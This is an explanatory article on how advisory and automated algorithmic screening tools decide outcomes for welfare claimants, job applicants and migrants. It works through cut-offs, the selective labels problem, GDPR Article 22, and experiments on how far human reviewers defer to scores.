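# Advisory and automated decision-making in high-stakes algorithmic screening

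## What advisory and automated screening are

Algorithmic screening is the use of software to score, rank, sort or flag people before somebody makes a decision about them. Employers apply it to job applicants, banks to borrowers, welfare offices to claimants, and police and border agencies to suspects and travellers. The stakes are high because the decision that follows can leave a person without a job, a home or an income, or keep them out of a country.

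Many operators of these screening tools describe them as advisory, meaning that the software provides an assessment and a person decides. A decision is automated when a system determines the outcome without a person judging the individual case. The word "advisory" describes who has the formal authority to decide, not how much the software influences the result in practice.

### One application, from form to appeal

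In a hypothetical case, a city offers a rent grant and 10,000 households apply, including Ana's. A tool uses her application form, her tax record and the city's file on her earlier claims to compute a score between 0 and 100, which the city treats as an estimate of how badly her household needs help. The tool scores the other applicants the same way and ranks them all. Ana scores 61. The caseworkers have time to read only 2,000 files before the money must go out, so they start at the top of the ranking. They run out of time at a score of 64, before reaching Ana's file.

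That 64 is the cut-off, the score or rank below which a case goes no further. It came from a shortage of staff and isn't written in any rule, but the effect on Ana is the same as if the city had written it into its rules. She is screened out, meaning that her case stopped at the tool's stage and no person considered it on its merits, and she gets a standard letter of refusal.

If Ana scores 70 instead, her file goes to a reviewer, a person who sees the tool's output on a case and may depart from it. The reviewer's screen shows the 70 and a recommendation to refuse. The reviewer may notice that the tax record dates from before Ana lost her job and recommend a grant, or may have forty files to finish by five o'clock and click "accept". The decision-maker, the person with formal authority over the outcome, is the reviewer in a small office and a manager in a larger one.

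If the answer is no, Ana can appeal and ask another official to review the decision. But appeals correct fewer mistakes than they could. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), a study of automation in US government agencies, the law professor Danielle Citron argued that poor notice discourages some people from seeking a hearing, and that hearing officers tend to presume the computer is right.

Two rates describe how such a process performs. The miss rate is the share of deserving applicants who are not selected. Suppose a careful reading of all 10,000 files would have found 1,000 households that deserve the grant, and 700 of them are in the top 2,000. Caseworkers never read the other 300 files, so the miss rate is already 30 per cent before review begins. The override rate is the share of reviewed files in which reviewers depart from the tool's advice. If they do so in 100 of the 2,000 files,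 the rate is 5 per cent.

The city can calculate the override rate from its own records, but to measure the miss rate, someone would have to read the files that no one reviewed. The override rate is also hard to interpret. The reviewer's final decision matched the tool's advice in 1,900 cases, but the city cannot tell from the records which of these were real agreement and which were deference, meaning that the reviewer followed the tool's advice where their own judgement would have differed.

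### From full automation to advice on a single case

In practice, systems vary in how much of the decision they leave to a person. In fully automated systems, nobody intervenes. Citron's examples include a US programme that matches the names of enrolled pupils against those of families on certain benefits and registers the matching children for free or cheaper school lunches.

Other systems automate only the favourable answers. Palmiotto (2024) describes two in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, a study of European migration and asylum systems. Under the rules of ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation scheme for visitors who need no visa, the system issues an authorisation automatically if its checks against databases, a watchlist and risk indicators produce no hit. If there is a hit, officials in a national unit decide. Norway's immigration directorate applies the same principle to family residence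 and citizenship applications. In both schemes, a person handles the file before any application is refused.

Other systems do the reverse and automate refusals. Citron describes payment systems in Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, that refuse part of a medical provider's claim before any human checks it. If a provider bills for twelve services and state policy normally covers ten, the system pays for ten without anyone checking whether exceptional circumstances would justify the other two. The provider can request a review afterwards. In Ana's city, the tool's ranking is likewise enough to refuse the 8,000 households below the cut-off, while an award always requires a caseworker.

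Some tools only sort or flag cases. For the EU Settlement Scheme, through which European residents applied to stay in the United Kingdom after Brexit, the British government used software to grade applications and assign the harder ones to more senior caseworkers. Since 2019, the Home Office, the UK interior ministry, has used a tool to detect sham marriages that sorts couples into green and red. Officials may then interview a couple marked red, visit their home or delay the wedding for up to seventy days. Palmiotto objects to the ministry's word "triage" and proposes "automated suspicion", because the tool's output starts an investigation of a particular couple as well as arranging the office's workload.

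The last category is advice on a single case. The standard example is a bank employee who decides on a loan after seeing a computer's credit assessment. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a report for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) uses this example to distinguish partly automatic decisions from fully automatic ones, and adds that many of the risks of discrimination are similar in both.

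Citron had similarly concluded that the practical distinction between fully automated and mixed systems "should not be overstated". Eligibility workers in Colorado, California and Texas reviewed and finalised the recommendations of automated benefits systems, but vast numbers of decisions were still wrong, which Citron blamed on the workers' trust in computers. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than nine hundred incorrect rules into Colorado's system. One of them denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer on grounds that no law authorised.

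The inference is sound, though trust may be only part of the cause. Colorado's workers entered fictitious data to get around the system's errors, which suggests that they had noticed the errors but lacked a proper way to correct them.

### Why institutions call a tool advisory

Institutions want screening tools because they have large numbers of cases to process. The EU Settlement Scheme had drawn more than 7.2 million applications by the end of March 2023, according to Palmiotto. Institutions also want to save money. Citron reports that Florida cut the workforce of its Department of Children and Family Services by 43 per cent after automating public benefits. An institution that calls its software advisory, rather than announcing that the software now makes its decisions, gets a sorted queue and leaves its officials' formal powers unchanged.

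It may also avoid some legal duties, because certain rules apply only to decisions made without real human input. The best known is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of the law on human involvement in algorithmic decisions, lists regulatory arbitrage, liability rules and the shielding of decisions from challenge among the ways in which law encourages operators to include a person.

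*Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) is mainly about liability, and border searches are one of its cases. Software scores airline passengers using their booking records and other data, and police officers search the passengers it selects. An officer who searches the wrong person is personally answerable, even though the error may have begun in the software. Wagner found no framework for holding the developers answerable.

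People may resent a process with no human in it. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) point out in *Strange Loops* that this gives companies and agencies an incentive to keep up the appearance of human involvement even where the machine has full control. They do not treat every such appearance as fraud, because it can help people through a transition to new technology, and people who receive grave news often want to hear it from a human being.

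Many operators also sincerely intend a person to make the decision. Florida's benefits system had an eligibility worker judge, after a telephone interview, whether a family's circumstances amounted to a "hardship" that justified longer support, because no table of rules captures hardship well. Other institutions are required to involve people. Crootof and colleagues count over forty US government policies that require human oversight of, or involvement in, algorithmic decisions.

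A reviewer may or may not be effective, whether the motive is sincere or self-interested. The European Commission has argued that automated case allocation is low-risk because officials would redirect any unsuitable cases they received. This is a reasonable argument about workload, but Palmiotto responds that in a hospital emergency room, a patient wrongly given a green code instead of a red one may come to serious harm before anyone redirects them.

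### How the idea took shape

According to *France*, Kayser-Bril's survey for the research organisation AlgorithmWatch, French lawmakers first dealt with automated decision-making in 1978, when they passed a law that Kayser-Bril describes as an unconditional ban. Screening tools spread nonetheless, and in the 1980s a British medical school with far more applicants than places built a program to help sort them, modelled on its own past admissions. Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts that the program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, as the school's selectors apparently had before it.

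The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 took a narrower approach. Its Article 15 covered significant decisions "based solely on automated processing of data", and Bygrave (2000) describes it in *Minding the machine* as a qualified right. The GDPR kept the word "solely", so whether a decision is covered still depends on whether a person took part and how much that person had to do.

In 2008, Citron argued against the assumption that human participation in a decision was enough. In 2019, Wagner used the term "quasi-automation" for this problem, in which a process is fully automated except that a person rubber-stamps the results. The signs include reviewers who have too little time, training or information, and who hardly ever disagree with the machine. Meaningful human involvement, by contrast, is review by a person with the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome.

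Wagner's evidence includes press reports, conversations with people who know the systems, and an estimate by Frontex, the EU border agency, that a border guard has on average twelve seconds to judge a traveller. This evidence makes quasi-automation plausible in those settings but does not measure how common it is.

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues added a second question in the same year. Besides asking whether a person really influences the case, they asked whether one appears to. The answers combine into four types:

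| | A person really influences the case | No person influences the case |
|---|---|---|
| **A person appears to be involved** | Manifest humanity | Skeuomorphic humanity |
| **No person appears to be involved** | Faux automation | Full automation |

A skeuomorph is an ornament left over from an older design, such as the shutter click of a phone camera. The paper's example of a human skeuomorph is a clerk at a vehicle licensing office who regretfully rejects a digital insurance card and has no power to make an exception. Applicants may waste effort trying to persuade such a clerk because they wrongly believe the clerk has discretion.

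Ana's city shows why it is hard to classify a whole system as advisory or automated. If she scores 70, a reviewer can change the result, but if she scores 61, she has no reviewer, even though the city, the tool and the published description of the scheme are the same. In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale (2021) observed that a multi-stage process can have adequate human input in general and still leave some people without any. They also observed that automation early in a process may rule out later results, whatever a person does at the end. Mireille Hildebrandt wrote in a 2022 review for the online journal Jotwell that focusing on the final decision ignores how earlier automated ones shape the choices open to whoever makes it.

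### Selection and deference

An advisory tool can therefore settle outcomes through selection, by determining who reaches a human reviewer, and through deference, by influencing what that reviewer then does. Ana is harmed by selection at 61 and exposed to deference at 70.

A system can select which cases reach a human reviewer without scoring them. In 2005, Florida's online benefits form required applicants to choose their status from a menu that had no option for relatives claiming on a child's behalf, although state law entitled them to apply. Citron reports that people could apply only through the form, so eligibility workers never received these families' claims and could not correct the omission, however independent their judgment was. Similarly, Wagner describes how the number of user complaints helped determine which Facebook posts human moderators saw.

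Being sent on to a human reviewer can help or harm someone, depending on the setting. In screening for grants or jobs, the harm falls on applicants whom no reviewer considers, while in fraud inquiries or border searches it falls on the people the tool sends forward. A missed case in those searches and inquiries means that a guilty person is left alone.

A reviewer who opens a file may still defer to the machine's advice. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Reviewers may also follow the advice because they lack time or, as Zuiderveen Borgesius notes, to reduce their own responsibility for the result.

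The two effects can be hard to tell apart from outside. Between 2015 and 2020 the Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officials scrutinised the higher-risk groups more closely. When campaigners challenged the tool in court, the ministry replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". But applicants of certain nationalities waited longer and were refused more often. This pattern could have come from closer scrutiny, from officials' readiness to believe a bad rating, or from real differences between the applications. The ministry withdrew the tool in August 2020, before a hearing, and its full workings remain unknown.

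The remedies also differ, and one can work against the other. Suppose Ana's city, worried about rubber-stamping, tells its caseworkers to spend twice as long on each file but hires no one. They probably defer less, but they now read 1,000 files instead of 2,000. The cut-off rises well above 64, and no caseworker reads the files of 1,000 households that would otherwise have had a hurried review.

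## How a first sift decides who is never considered

Suppose an employer receives 10,000 applications for its graduate scheme, 500 of them from suitable people. A screening tool passes 1,000 applications to the hiring managers, including 350 from suitable people. It screens out the other 9,000, including 150 from suitable people. Even if the managers judge every file they receive correctly, the employer loses those 150 applicants, because the managers never see their applications.

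### How misses accumulate

Let m1 be the tool's miss rate, the share of all suitable applicants whom it screens out. Let m2 be the managers' miss rate, the share of suitable applicants who reach them and whom they reject. The tool loses m1 of the suitable applicants, and the managers then lose m2 of the remaining 1 − m1, so:

total miss rate = m1 + (1 − m1) · m2

The second term cannot be negative, so the total never falls below m1. In the example, m1 is 150 out of 500, or 30 per cent, which is also the total if the managers wrongly reject no one. If they wrongly reject 10 per cent of the 350 suitable applicants they see, they lose another 35 people, and the total rises to 185 out of 500, or 37 per cent.

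From that position, cutting the tool's miss rate by one percentage point lowers the total by 0.9 points, while the same cut in the managers' rate lowers it by 0.7. Extra stages increase the loss. Three stages that each miss 10 per cent of the suitable people who reach them together miss about 27 per cent of all suitable applicants.

A careful manager can, however, correct the opposite mistake by rejecting all 650 unsuitable applicants whom the tool passed. Similarly, an investigator in a fraud inquiry can clear an innocent person whom the software flagged.

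Even so, the employer might not do better without the tool. Managers who have time to read 1,000 files carefully would have a tenth as long for each file if they read all 10,000. If rushing made them miss 40 per cent of the suitable applicants, they would lose 200 people, more than the 185 lost with the tool. They might also share the tool's preferences, and would then have rejected many of the 150 anyway.

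A first stage also tends to have the least information. *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection* (2019) points out that later stages often reveal new facts about the people who reach them, which the early selection has to do without. An applicant can explain a gap in a CV at an interview, but only if they pass the sift. A tool may therefore make the best possible use of its data and still have a high miss rate.

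Differences between groups can compound in the same way. *Fair Pipelines* (2017) models an interview stage followed by a hiring stage and shows that, under certain assumptions, the disparities at the two stages multiply. If suitable women get through each stage at 90 per cent of the rate for suitable men, they get through both at 81 per cent of the men's rate. Favouring the remaining women at the second stage could restore the overall rate for women, but it wouldn't help those already rejected at the first.

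### Why the lost applicants stay hidden

The employer finds out how its recruits perform, but it can't find out how the 150 would have performed because they never worked there. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is the recorded outcome that developers use to train or test a tool, and past decisions determine which people have one.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) expresses the problem as Y = Z · Y\*. Here Y\* is a person's true outcome, Z is 1 if that outcome was observed and 0 if not, and Y is what appears in the data. When Z is 0, Y is also 0 regardless of Y\*, so a suitable applicant whom the tool rejected looks the same in the data as an unsuitable one.

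Much of the research concerns bail. Courts use risk tools to predict whether a defendant will miss a hearing or commit another crime if released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that when a judge detains someone, nobody can observe whether that person would have done either. It adds that the problem is widespread outside criminal justice too, especially where decisions screen people in or out.

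This makes a tool's record look better than it is. Suppose the employer has 100 posts to fill. The tool described above passes 350 suitable applicants, while a far worse one might pass only 100, missing 80 per cent of the suitable applicants. If managers then chose flawlessly, they would fill every post with a suitable person whichever tool was used, and staff appraisals would show no difference between the tools. The missing outcomes can also make a tool look worse on some measures, because a score usually predicts performance less well among people who all scored highly than it would across all applicants.

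Statistical methods can fill the gap only by making strong assumptions. The 2026 paper on algorithmic frontiers obtains single estimates under two of them. One is that selection was unrelated to the outcome among people with the same recorded data. The other, called strict overlap, is that every kind of person had a real chance of selection.

Human selectors often violate the first assumption. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes that judges probably rely on private information that the data do not fully capture, and that ignoring this makes evaluations misleading. A fixed cut-off violates the second assumption, because nobody below it can be selected. The employer's process combines a cut-off with human choice, so it may violate both. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), De-Arteaga,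 Dubrawski and Chouldechova warn that standard corrections often fail even when no hidden information influenced the selection.

Courts assign bail cases to judges almost at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict one would detain, so researchers can observe what those defendants do after release. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes how earlier studies used this variation to compare algorithms with judges. An employer that applies one tool and one cut-off to every applicant has no such variation from which to learn about the people it rejects.

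Retraining can repeat the original error. Suppose the tool wrongly marks down applicants who have spent two years out of work. A year later, the developer retrains it on records of the people the employer hired. Hardly any of them had such a gap, so the new data contain almost nothing that could correct the mistake.

Developers can also fill in the missing outcomes. Lenders use a technique called reject inference, and *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes a version that gives each unobserved case the outcome predicted by a model of the observed ones. The less the unobserved cases resemble the observed ones, the less reliable these predictions are. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose that when several experts consistently reject a certain kind of case, the developer should record a negative outcome for it.

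This is reasonable when the experts are right, but any mistake they share becomes part of the training data. Software increases the danger, because a tool that applies one rule is consistent even when the rule is bad. If the employer labelled all 9,000 rejected applicants as unsuitable, fewer than 2 per cent of those labels would be wrong, but the wrongly labelled people would make up 30 per cent of all suitable applicants. De-Arteaga and colleagues recognise the risk and suggest that their approach can also test whether such data would produce unreliable or discriminatory models.

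*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) ran a simulation based on child maltreatment hotlines, where staff learn the outcomes of only the reports they screen in. The researchers trained models on those cases alone, then tested them against the true outcomes for everyone, which would not be available at a real hotline. Every model performed worse than it had with complete data, except one that predicted the staff's decisions rather than outcomes. The experiment shows how the damage arises but does not measure it at any actual hotline.

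### Five complications in multi-stage processes

Binns and Veale examined how Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, applies to multi-stage processes. In a 2020 talk at CIPIL, a Cambridge University centre for information law, Binns described three roles for automated systems: supporting a decision, sorting cases, and consolidating several human decisions, such as by averaging three examiners' marks. He argued that some ambiguities would remain even if everyone agreed on what counts as meaningful human input and as a significant effect. His paper with Veale, *Is That Your Final Decision?*, identifies five complications.

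In selective automation, only some people get human input. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, found this in recruitment. It gathered evidence from over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager whose software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates, may review some amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them.

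The regulator treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though a person made the final click. It says it frequently saw evidence of managers neglecting low scorers. This is good evidence that the pattern exists, but the sample is too small to establish how common it is across the economy.

It may also be unclear which step is "the decision". If a credit agency calculates a score and a bank then refuses a loan, the decision could be the score, the refusal or both. Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, argue that an automated score or ranking can be a decision in its own right, even if a human makes another one afterwards. To the objection that this makes the word "solely" in Article 22 redundant, they reply that the article still excludes the later human decision and covers only the earlier automated one.

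That answer lets us keep the word, but it shifts the argument to how much an early step must affect someone before it counts. In earlier British guidance, *What is the impact of Article 22 of the UK GDPR*, the ICO told organisations to find the step that "produces or overwhelmingly determines" the effect. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that the EU Court of Justice has used a similar test for credit scores, asking whether the final decision was decisively based on the automated one. In the graduate scheme, either test gives different results for different applicants, because the sift determines the outcome for the 9,000 it stops, while the managers normally determine it for the other 1,000.

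It is also unclear whether an effect must actually happen to count as significant, or whether a possible effect is enough. SyRI was a Dutch government system that combined official records to flag people who might be committing welfare fraud. An official who received a risk report on someone might investigate or do nothing. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) recounts that the court considered the submission of a report a significant effect, though not a legal one. The judges did not rule on whether Article 22 applied.

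*Another View on Article 22 GDPR* proposes a different boundary, under which not being selected in a transaction is insignificant, but being flagged or down-ranked in a way that affects future opportunities is significant. On that view, a courier has no complaint about missing one delivery, but may have one if the app moves them to the bottom of its list. The boundary is harder to apply to jobs. A rejected applicant has also merely not been selected, yet the GDPR's introductory text gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of what Article 22 covers.

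Automation early in a process can also rule out later outcomes. Job platforms such as LinkedIn and ZipRecruiter use machine learning to decide which applicants to recommend for an opening, according to *Hiring as Exploration* (2024). This affects even employers that never bought a screening tool. The owner of a small firm may read every recommended profile carefully and judge each one independently, but will not consider someone the platform left out unless that person reaches the owner another way or the owner looks beyond the recommendations.

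The remaining problem is that people who focus on the final step can fail to examine earlier ones. Unlike foreclosure, this can happen even when every outcome remains possible. An auditor who looked only at the end of the Home Office's visa process would have found an official with full power to grant or refuse each visa, and would have missed the tool's influence on how closely that official examined each application. In the Jotwell review, Hildebrandt suggests that this may be the most significant of the five problems.

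### Hard cases

To tell whether a tool has decided against a particular applicant, one can ask whether its output determined the result and whether anyone considered the application on its merits. Five variations on the graduate scheme test this approach.

**A ranking with no cut-off.** The employer gives its managers all 10,000 applications in ranked order and lets them read as many as they like. If they run out of time after 1,000, the outcome is the same as before. The shortage of time limits how many applications they read, but the tool has still decided against the other 9,000 applicants, since any of them would have been read if ranked higher.

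How often this happens depends on the number of applications. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, report an average of 2,404 applications per position on one hiring platform, which would take 120 hours to read at three minutes each. *Hiring as Exploration* cites figures showing that the average corporate opening drew 200 applications in 2020, up from 100 in 2010. A manager could read 200 in ten hours at the same pace. Earlier research cited by Bommasani and colleagues found that people in the bottom half of a ranking could still be shortlisted 18 to 31 per cent of the time when there were fewer applications.

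Managers may also read a smaller share of applications further down the ranking. Suppose that of 500 suitable applicants, 350 are in the top 1,000, 100 are in the next 2,000 and 50 are further down. The managers read all of the top group, a random quarter of the next and nothing below that. They can expect to see 375 suitable people, so the miss rate before they judge anyone is 25 per cent. In the middle group, the tool's ranking gives each applicant a one-in-four chance of being read, and random selection determines which of them are.

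**A queue in which everyone is eventually seen.** Here the tool's miss rate is zero, and its ordering affects only when each person gets an answer. The EU Settlement Scheme is close to this case because it had no fixed number of places, so an early applicant could not use up a later one's chance. If the benefit can run out, the ordering can determine who receives it, even though someone eventually opens every file. For example, if managers make offers as they read and fill the last post at application 3,000, the remaining 7,000 applicants have no chance of a post. Delay can have the same effect when the need is urgent, since a rent grant is of little use after an eviction.

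A screening tool can be used only to add people to the managers' selection. Suppose the managers first choose 1,000 applications by their usual method, and the tool then searches the rest for people they overlooked. If the managers read the files it finds as well as the original 1,000, the tool cannot cause anyone to lose a reading. If their usual method misses 40 per cent of the suitable applicants and the tool recovers a quarter of those, the miss rate falls to 30 per cent. The tool affects who gets a second chance, but the managers' own method had already excluded everyone the tool leaves out.

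This holds only if the managers have time for the extra work. If they can read only 1,000 files and the tool adds 200, they must drop 200 others that they would otherwise have read. In fraud detection, the tool decides that the people it adds will be investigated, even if an official later decides the outcome.

If the employer replaces the tool with a lottery that passes 1,000 applications at random, on average only 50 of the 500 suitable people will get through. That is a miss rate of 90 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for the tool. The lottery still fits the definition of an automated decision, because it stops 9,000 applications that nobody has judged. However, it doesn't assess anyone or consistently favour one kind of applicant. Someone who entered ten such lotteries would have about a 65 per cent chance of getting through at least once, whereas a tool that wrongly rejects someone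 can do so every time they apply.

A lottery also avoids the selective labels problem at the first stage, because every kind of applicant has an equal chance of having their application read. The same reasoning supports reviewing a random sample of the cases a tool rejects.

**A human clerk applying the same rule.** Finally, the employer replaces the software with a clerk, who calculates the same score by hand, applies the same cut-off and rejects the same 150 people. If the clerk has no power to make exceptions, the rule alone determines who is rejected, and no one has considered those applicants on their merits, even though a person handled every form.

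For selection, the complaint is largely about rigid rules rather than software. But a clerk may notice that a rule is producing absurd results and tell a manager, while a program will flag them only if somebody has built in a check. The two cases may also differ in who chose the rule. An official who writes "reject anyone with less than two years' experience" has made a general choice and can be asked to defend it. When software learns its scoring from past data, there may be no official who chose the criterion that excluded an applicant. People do help to design and configure such tools, but the ICO does not count this as meaningful involvement, because it happens long before any individual applies.

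## How far people follow advice they are free to reject

A screening tool also affects applicants who get past the cut-off. If Ana scores 70, the tool recommends refusing her grant, and the outcome depends on whether the caseworker follows that recommendation.

### Measuring deference

A caseworker defers to a tool when they follow its advice but would have decided the same file differently without it. For example, a caseworker who refuses a grant because the tool recommends refusal is deferring if they would otherwise have awarded it. If they would have refused it anyway, they agree with the tool but do not defer to it.

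The recommendation might also send the caseworker back to the file, where they find a second income they had overlooked. This is justified agreement, because although the advice changed the decision, the caseworker has their own reason for refusing and could defend the refusal without mentioning the tool. Most experiments record only that a decision changed, so they can overstate deference by counting such cases.

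Caseworkers in Ana's city overrode the tool in 100 of 2,000 files, or 5 per cent. Suppose that, judging alone, they would have disagreed with it in 400 files. If the tool's advice never turned an agreement into a disagreement, it led them to give up 300 of those 400 disagreements, or three quarters. But caseworkers who would have disagreed with the tool in only 100 files anyway could produce the same override rate without deferring at all.

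| Agreement without advice | Agreement with advice | Override rate | Disagreements given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 5% | None |
| 90% | 95% | 5% | Half |
| 80% | 95% | 5% | Three quarters |

If a is the rate of agreement without advice and b is the rate with it, then:

share of disagreements given up = (b − a) / (1 − a)

This is a minimum, because some caseworkers may abandon a conclusion when they learn that it matches the tool's. If that happened in 40 of the 1,600 files, caseworkers must have switched to the tool's conclusion in 340 of the 400 disagreements, or 85 per cent, to bring the total to 1,900.

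The override rate also depends on how accurate the tool is. If the tool were wrong in 2 per cent of files, a perfect reviewer would override it in 2 per cent.

To measure deference, the city has to find out what its caseworkers would decide without the advice. It could withhold the recommendation in a random sample of files. Random selection would make those files similar to the rest, so any difference in decisions larger than chance would produce must come from the advice. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports a field experiment with this design, in which a judge received risk scores in randomly selected cases.

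The city could instead alter the advice at random and see whether caseworkers' decisions change with it, but a family might lose its grant because of a false score. Or it could ask caseworkers to record a judgement before they see the advice. This would show their decisions with and without the advice on the same file, although they may be more reluctant to change an answer they have already recorded. Comparing decisions from before and after the city bought the tool would give weaker evidence, because the applicants or the rules may also have changed.

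### Experiments on following advice

A simulated hiring task produced one of the largest effects. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States, who had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three candidates for interview. Two candidates were White, and two others were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. Earlier raters had judged these four candidates' work histories similarly strong. The fifth was plainly unqualified, which let the researchers exclude participants who weren't paying attention.

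Participants chose once without advice and then three times with recommendations from a simulated AI system. One set of recommendations was even-handed, one was moderately biased, and one exclusively favoured one racial group. The analysis covers 1,526 of these choices.

For high-status jobs, participants who had no advice picked more White than non-White candidates 49 per cent of the time. This rose to 90 per cent when the system recommended only the White candidates and fell to 9 per cent when it recommended only the non-White candidates. By the formula above, participants gave up at least 81 per cent of the choices that would have gone against the advice, whichever group it favoured. With moderate bias, they matched the system almost exactly, favouring White candidates 75 per cent of the time when it did so about 74 per cent of the time. Some participants who rated the recommendations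 as poor still followed them to a considerable extent.

The design helps explain the large effect. The candidates were equally qualified, so participants had little reason to prefer any of them and could let the recommendation break the tie with no apparent downside. The experiment shows that people can pass on a system's bias when they have no strong view of their own. It is weaker evidence that they would abandon a firm judgement, and no real job depended on their choices.

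People may also follow advice about some groups more readily than advice about others, a pattern called selective adherence. In two experiments on evaluating teachers, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Neither experiment showed automation bias. But in the second, participants tended to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference. An override rate averaged across groups could hide this pattern.

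A score can also change what people consider important. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises laboratory work by Green and Chen in which risk scores changed how much weight people gave to risk relative to other considerations. This could undermine a policy's goals even when people's predictions became more accurate. In Ana's city, for example, caseworkers who see a precise number for financial need might pay less attention to a child's disability, which the number leaves out.

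Lee and colleagues' own experiment found that admissions officers responded little to the advice. The officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each of 19,545 applications to a highly selective US university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. The researchers had built two similarly accurate models, which gave different scores to 73 per cent of applicants, and they chose at random which model's score the officers saw. This let them vary the advice without knowingly showing officers a worse score.

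Among the 14,305 applicants whose two scores differed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.21). The data rule out an effect of more than about one percentage point. Because the university admitted only about 4 per cent of these applicants, an effect of that size would still have improved their chances by roughly a quarter. The scores differed by a single step in about 45 per cent of these cases, but larger gaps had no consistent effect either.

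Every applicant had a score, so the experiment cannot show the effect of having one. Lee and colleagues also cannot tell whether the officers largely ignored the scores or relied on them but discounted small differences.

The university described its score as a rough guide to where officers should focus, and the officers also had essays and recommendation letters to read. Wilson's participants had an explicit recommendation, short CVs and about a minute for each qualified candidate. Any of these differences might explain why one group followed the advice and the other apparently did not, but neither experiment varied them separately.

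### Aversion and the Allegheny County hotline

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to disregard a tool's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even when the tool is more accurate than a person. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) review experiments in which people knowingly gave up accuracy to gain some control over an algorithm's output. They note that researchers have mostly found aversion in forecasting tasks, such as predicting students' results or a company's sales. Much of the work on automation bias concerns diagnostic tasks, such as a pilot's response to cockpit warnings, in which a correct answer exists and a person could in principle find it.

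People are not always averse to algorithmic forecasts. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people in Switzerland to predict how American pupils had ranked in a maths test. Participants chose whether to get an estimate from an algorithm or another person, knowing the two were equally accurate on average. Those who had to accept the estimate unchanged chose the algorithm 66 per cent of the time, and the share was 7 percentage points higher among those who could adjust it. Participants received no feedback on accuracy and so never saw the algorithm fail, which may explain why they showed no aversion.

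Some of the best evidence from real work comes from the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that used public records to score, from 1 to 20, the risk that a child would be removed from home or reported again. If the predicted risk of removal was in the highest band, a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

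After the tool arrived, the workers' choices matched its scores more closely, though they still investigated about 45 per cent of reports overall. They investigated 71 per cent of cases in the highest band, up from 58 per cent of equivalent cases before.

A technical fault then made it possible to see how workers responded to wrong scores. The system had miscalculated some inputs, so the scores workers saw were sometimes too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the displayed scores with the correct ones, using data on 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool was introduced. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, and around 30 per cent of the others. If workers had followed only the displayed score, the two rates would have been the same.

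Workers responded less consistently to scores that were too high. For most displayed scores, an overestimate made little difference to how often they investigated. But in the top band, they investigated 57 per cent of the cases that the fault had wrongly placed under the approval rule, compared with 66 per cent of all cases under the rule.

These workers may never have noticed that a score was wrong. They heard the phone call and could open the original records, so they could have recognised a dangerous situation, as a reviewer is meant to, without knowing that the tool had missed it. But the fault did not affect scores at random, and the data do not show how often workers disagreed with a score but followed it anyway. The workers had also learned to assess reports before the tool existed, and staff who have always worked with a score may find it harder to manage without one.

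### Whether departures improve decisions

A person who defers less does not necessarily decide better. Ana's caseworkers initially disagreed with the tool on 400 files. Suppose the tool was right about 300 of them and the caseworkers were right about 100. If they always followed the tool, they would make 100 mistakes on these files. If they overrode it only in the 100 cases where they were right, they would make none. But if they overrode it in 100 cases where the tool was right, they would make 200 mistakes. The override rate would be 5 per cent in the last two situations.

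In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, participants who could adjust the estimates changed 63 per cent of them. But their predictions were off by 18.0 percentile points on average, compared with 17.4 for the group that had to accept the estimates unchanged. They adjusted the estimates with the largest errors less often than the rest (60 per cent compared with 64 per cent) and by smaller amounts.

The loss of accuracy was small, but this is a poor result for anyone relying on a person to catch serious errors. The participants saw only the same short profile of each pupil that the algorithm used, so they had no independent way to tell when the algorithm was badly wrong.

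Allegheny's workers had more information, and the outcomes suggest that they used it well. Among families with displayed scores between 11 and 15 that the workers chose to investigate, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, but for only 15 per cent of the others. As with rejected job applicants, though, nobody learned what investigations of the screened-out families would have found.

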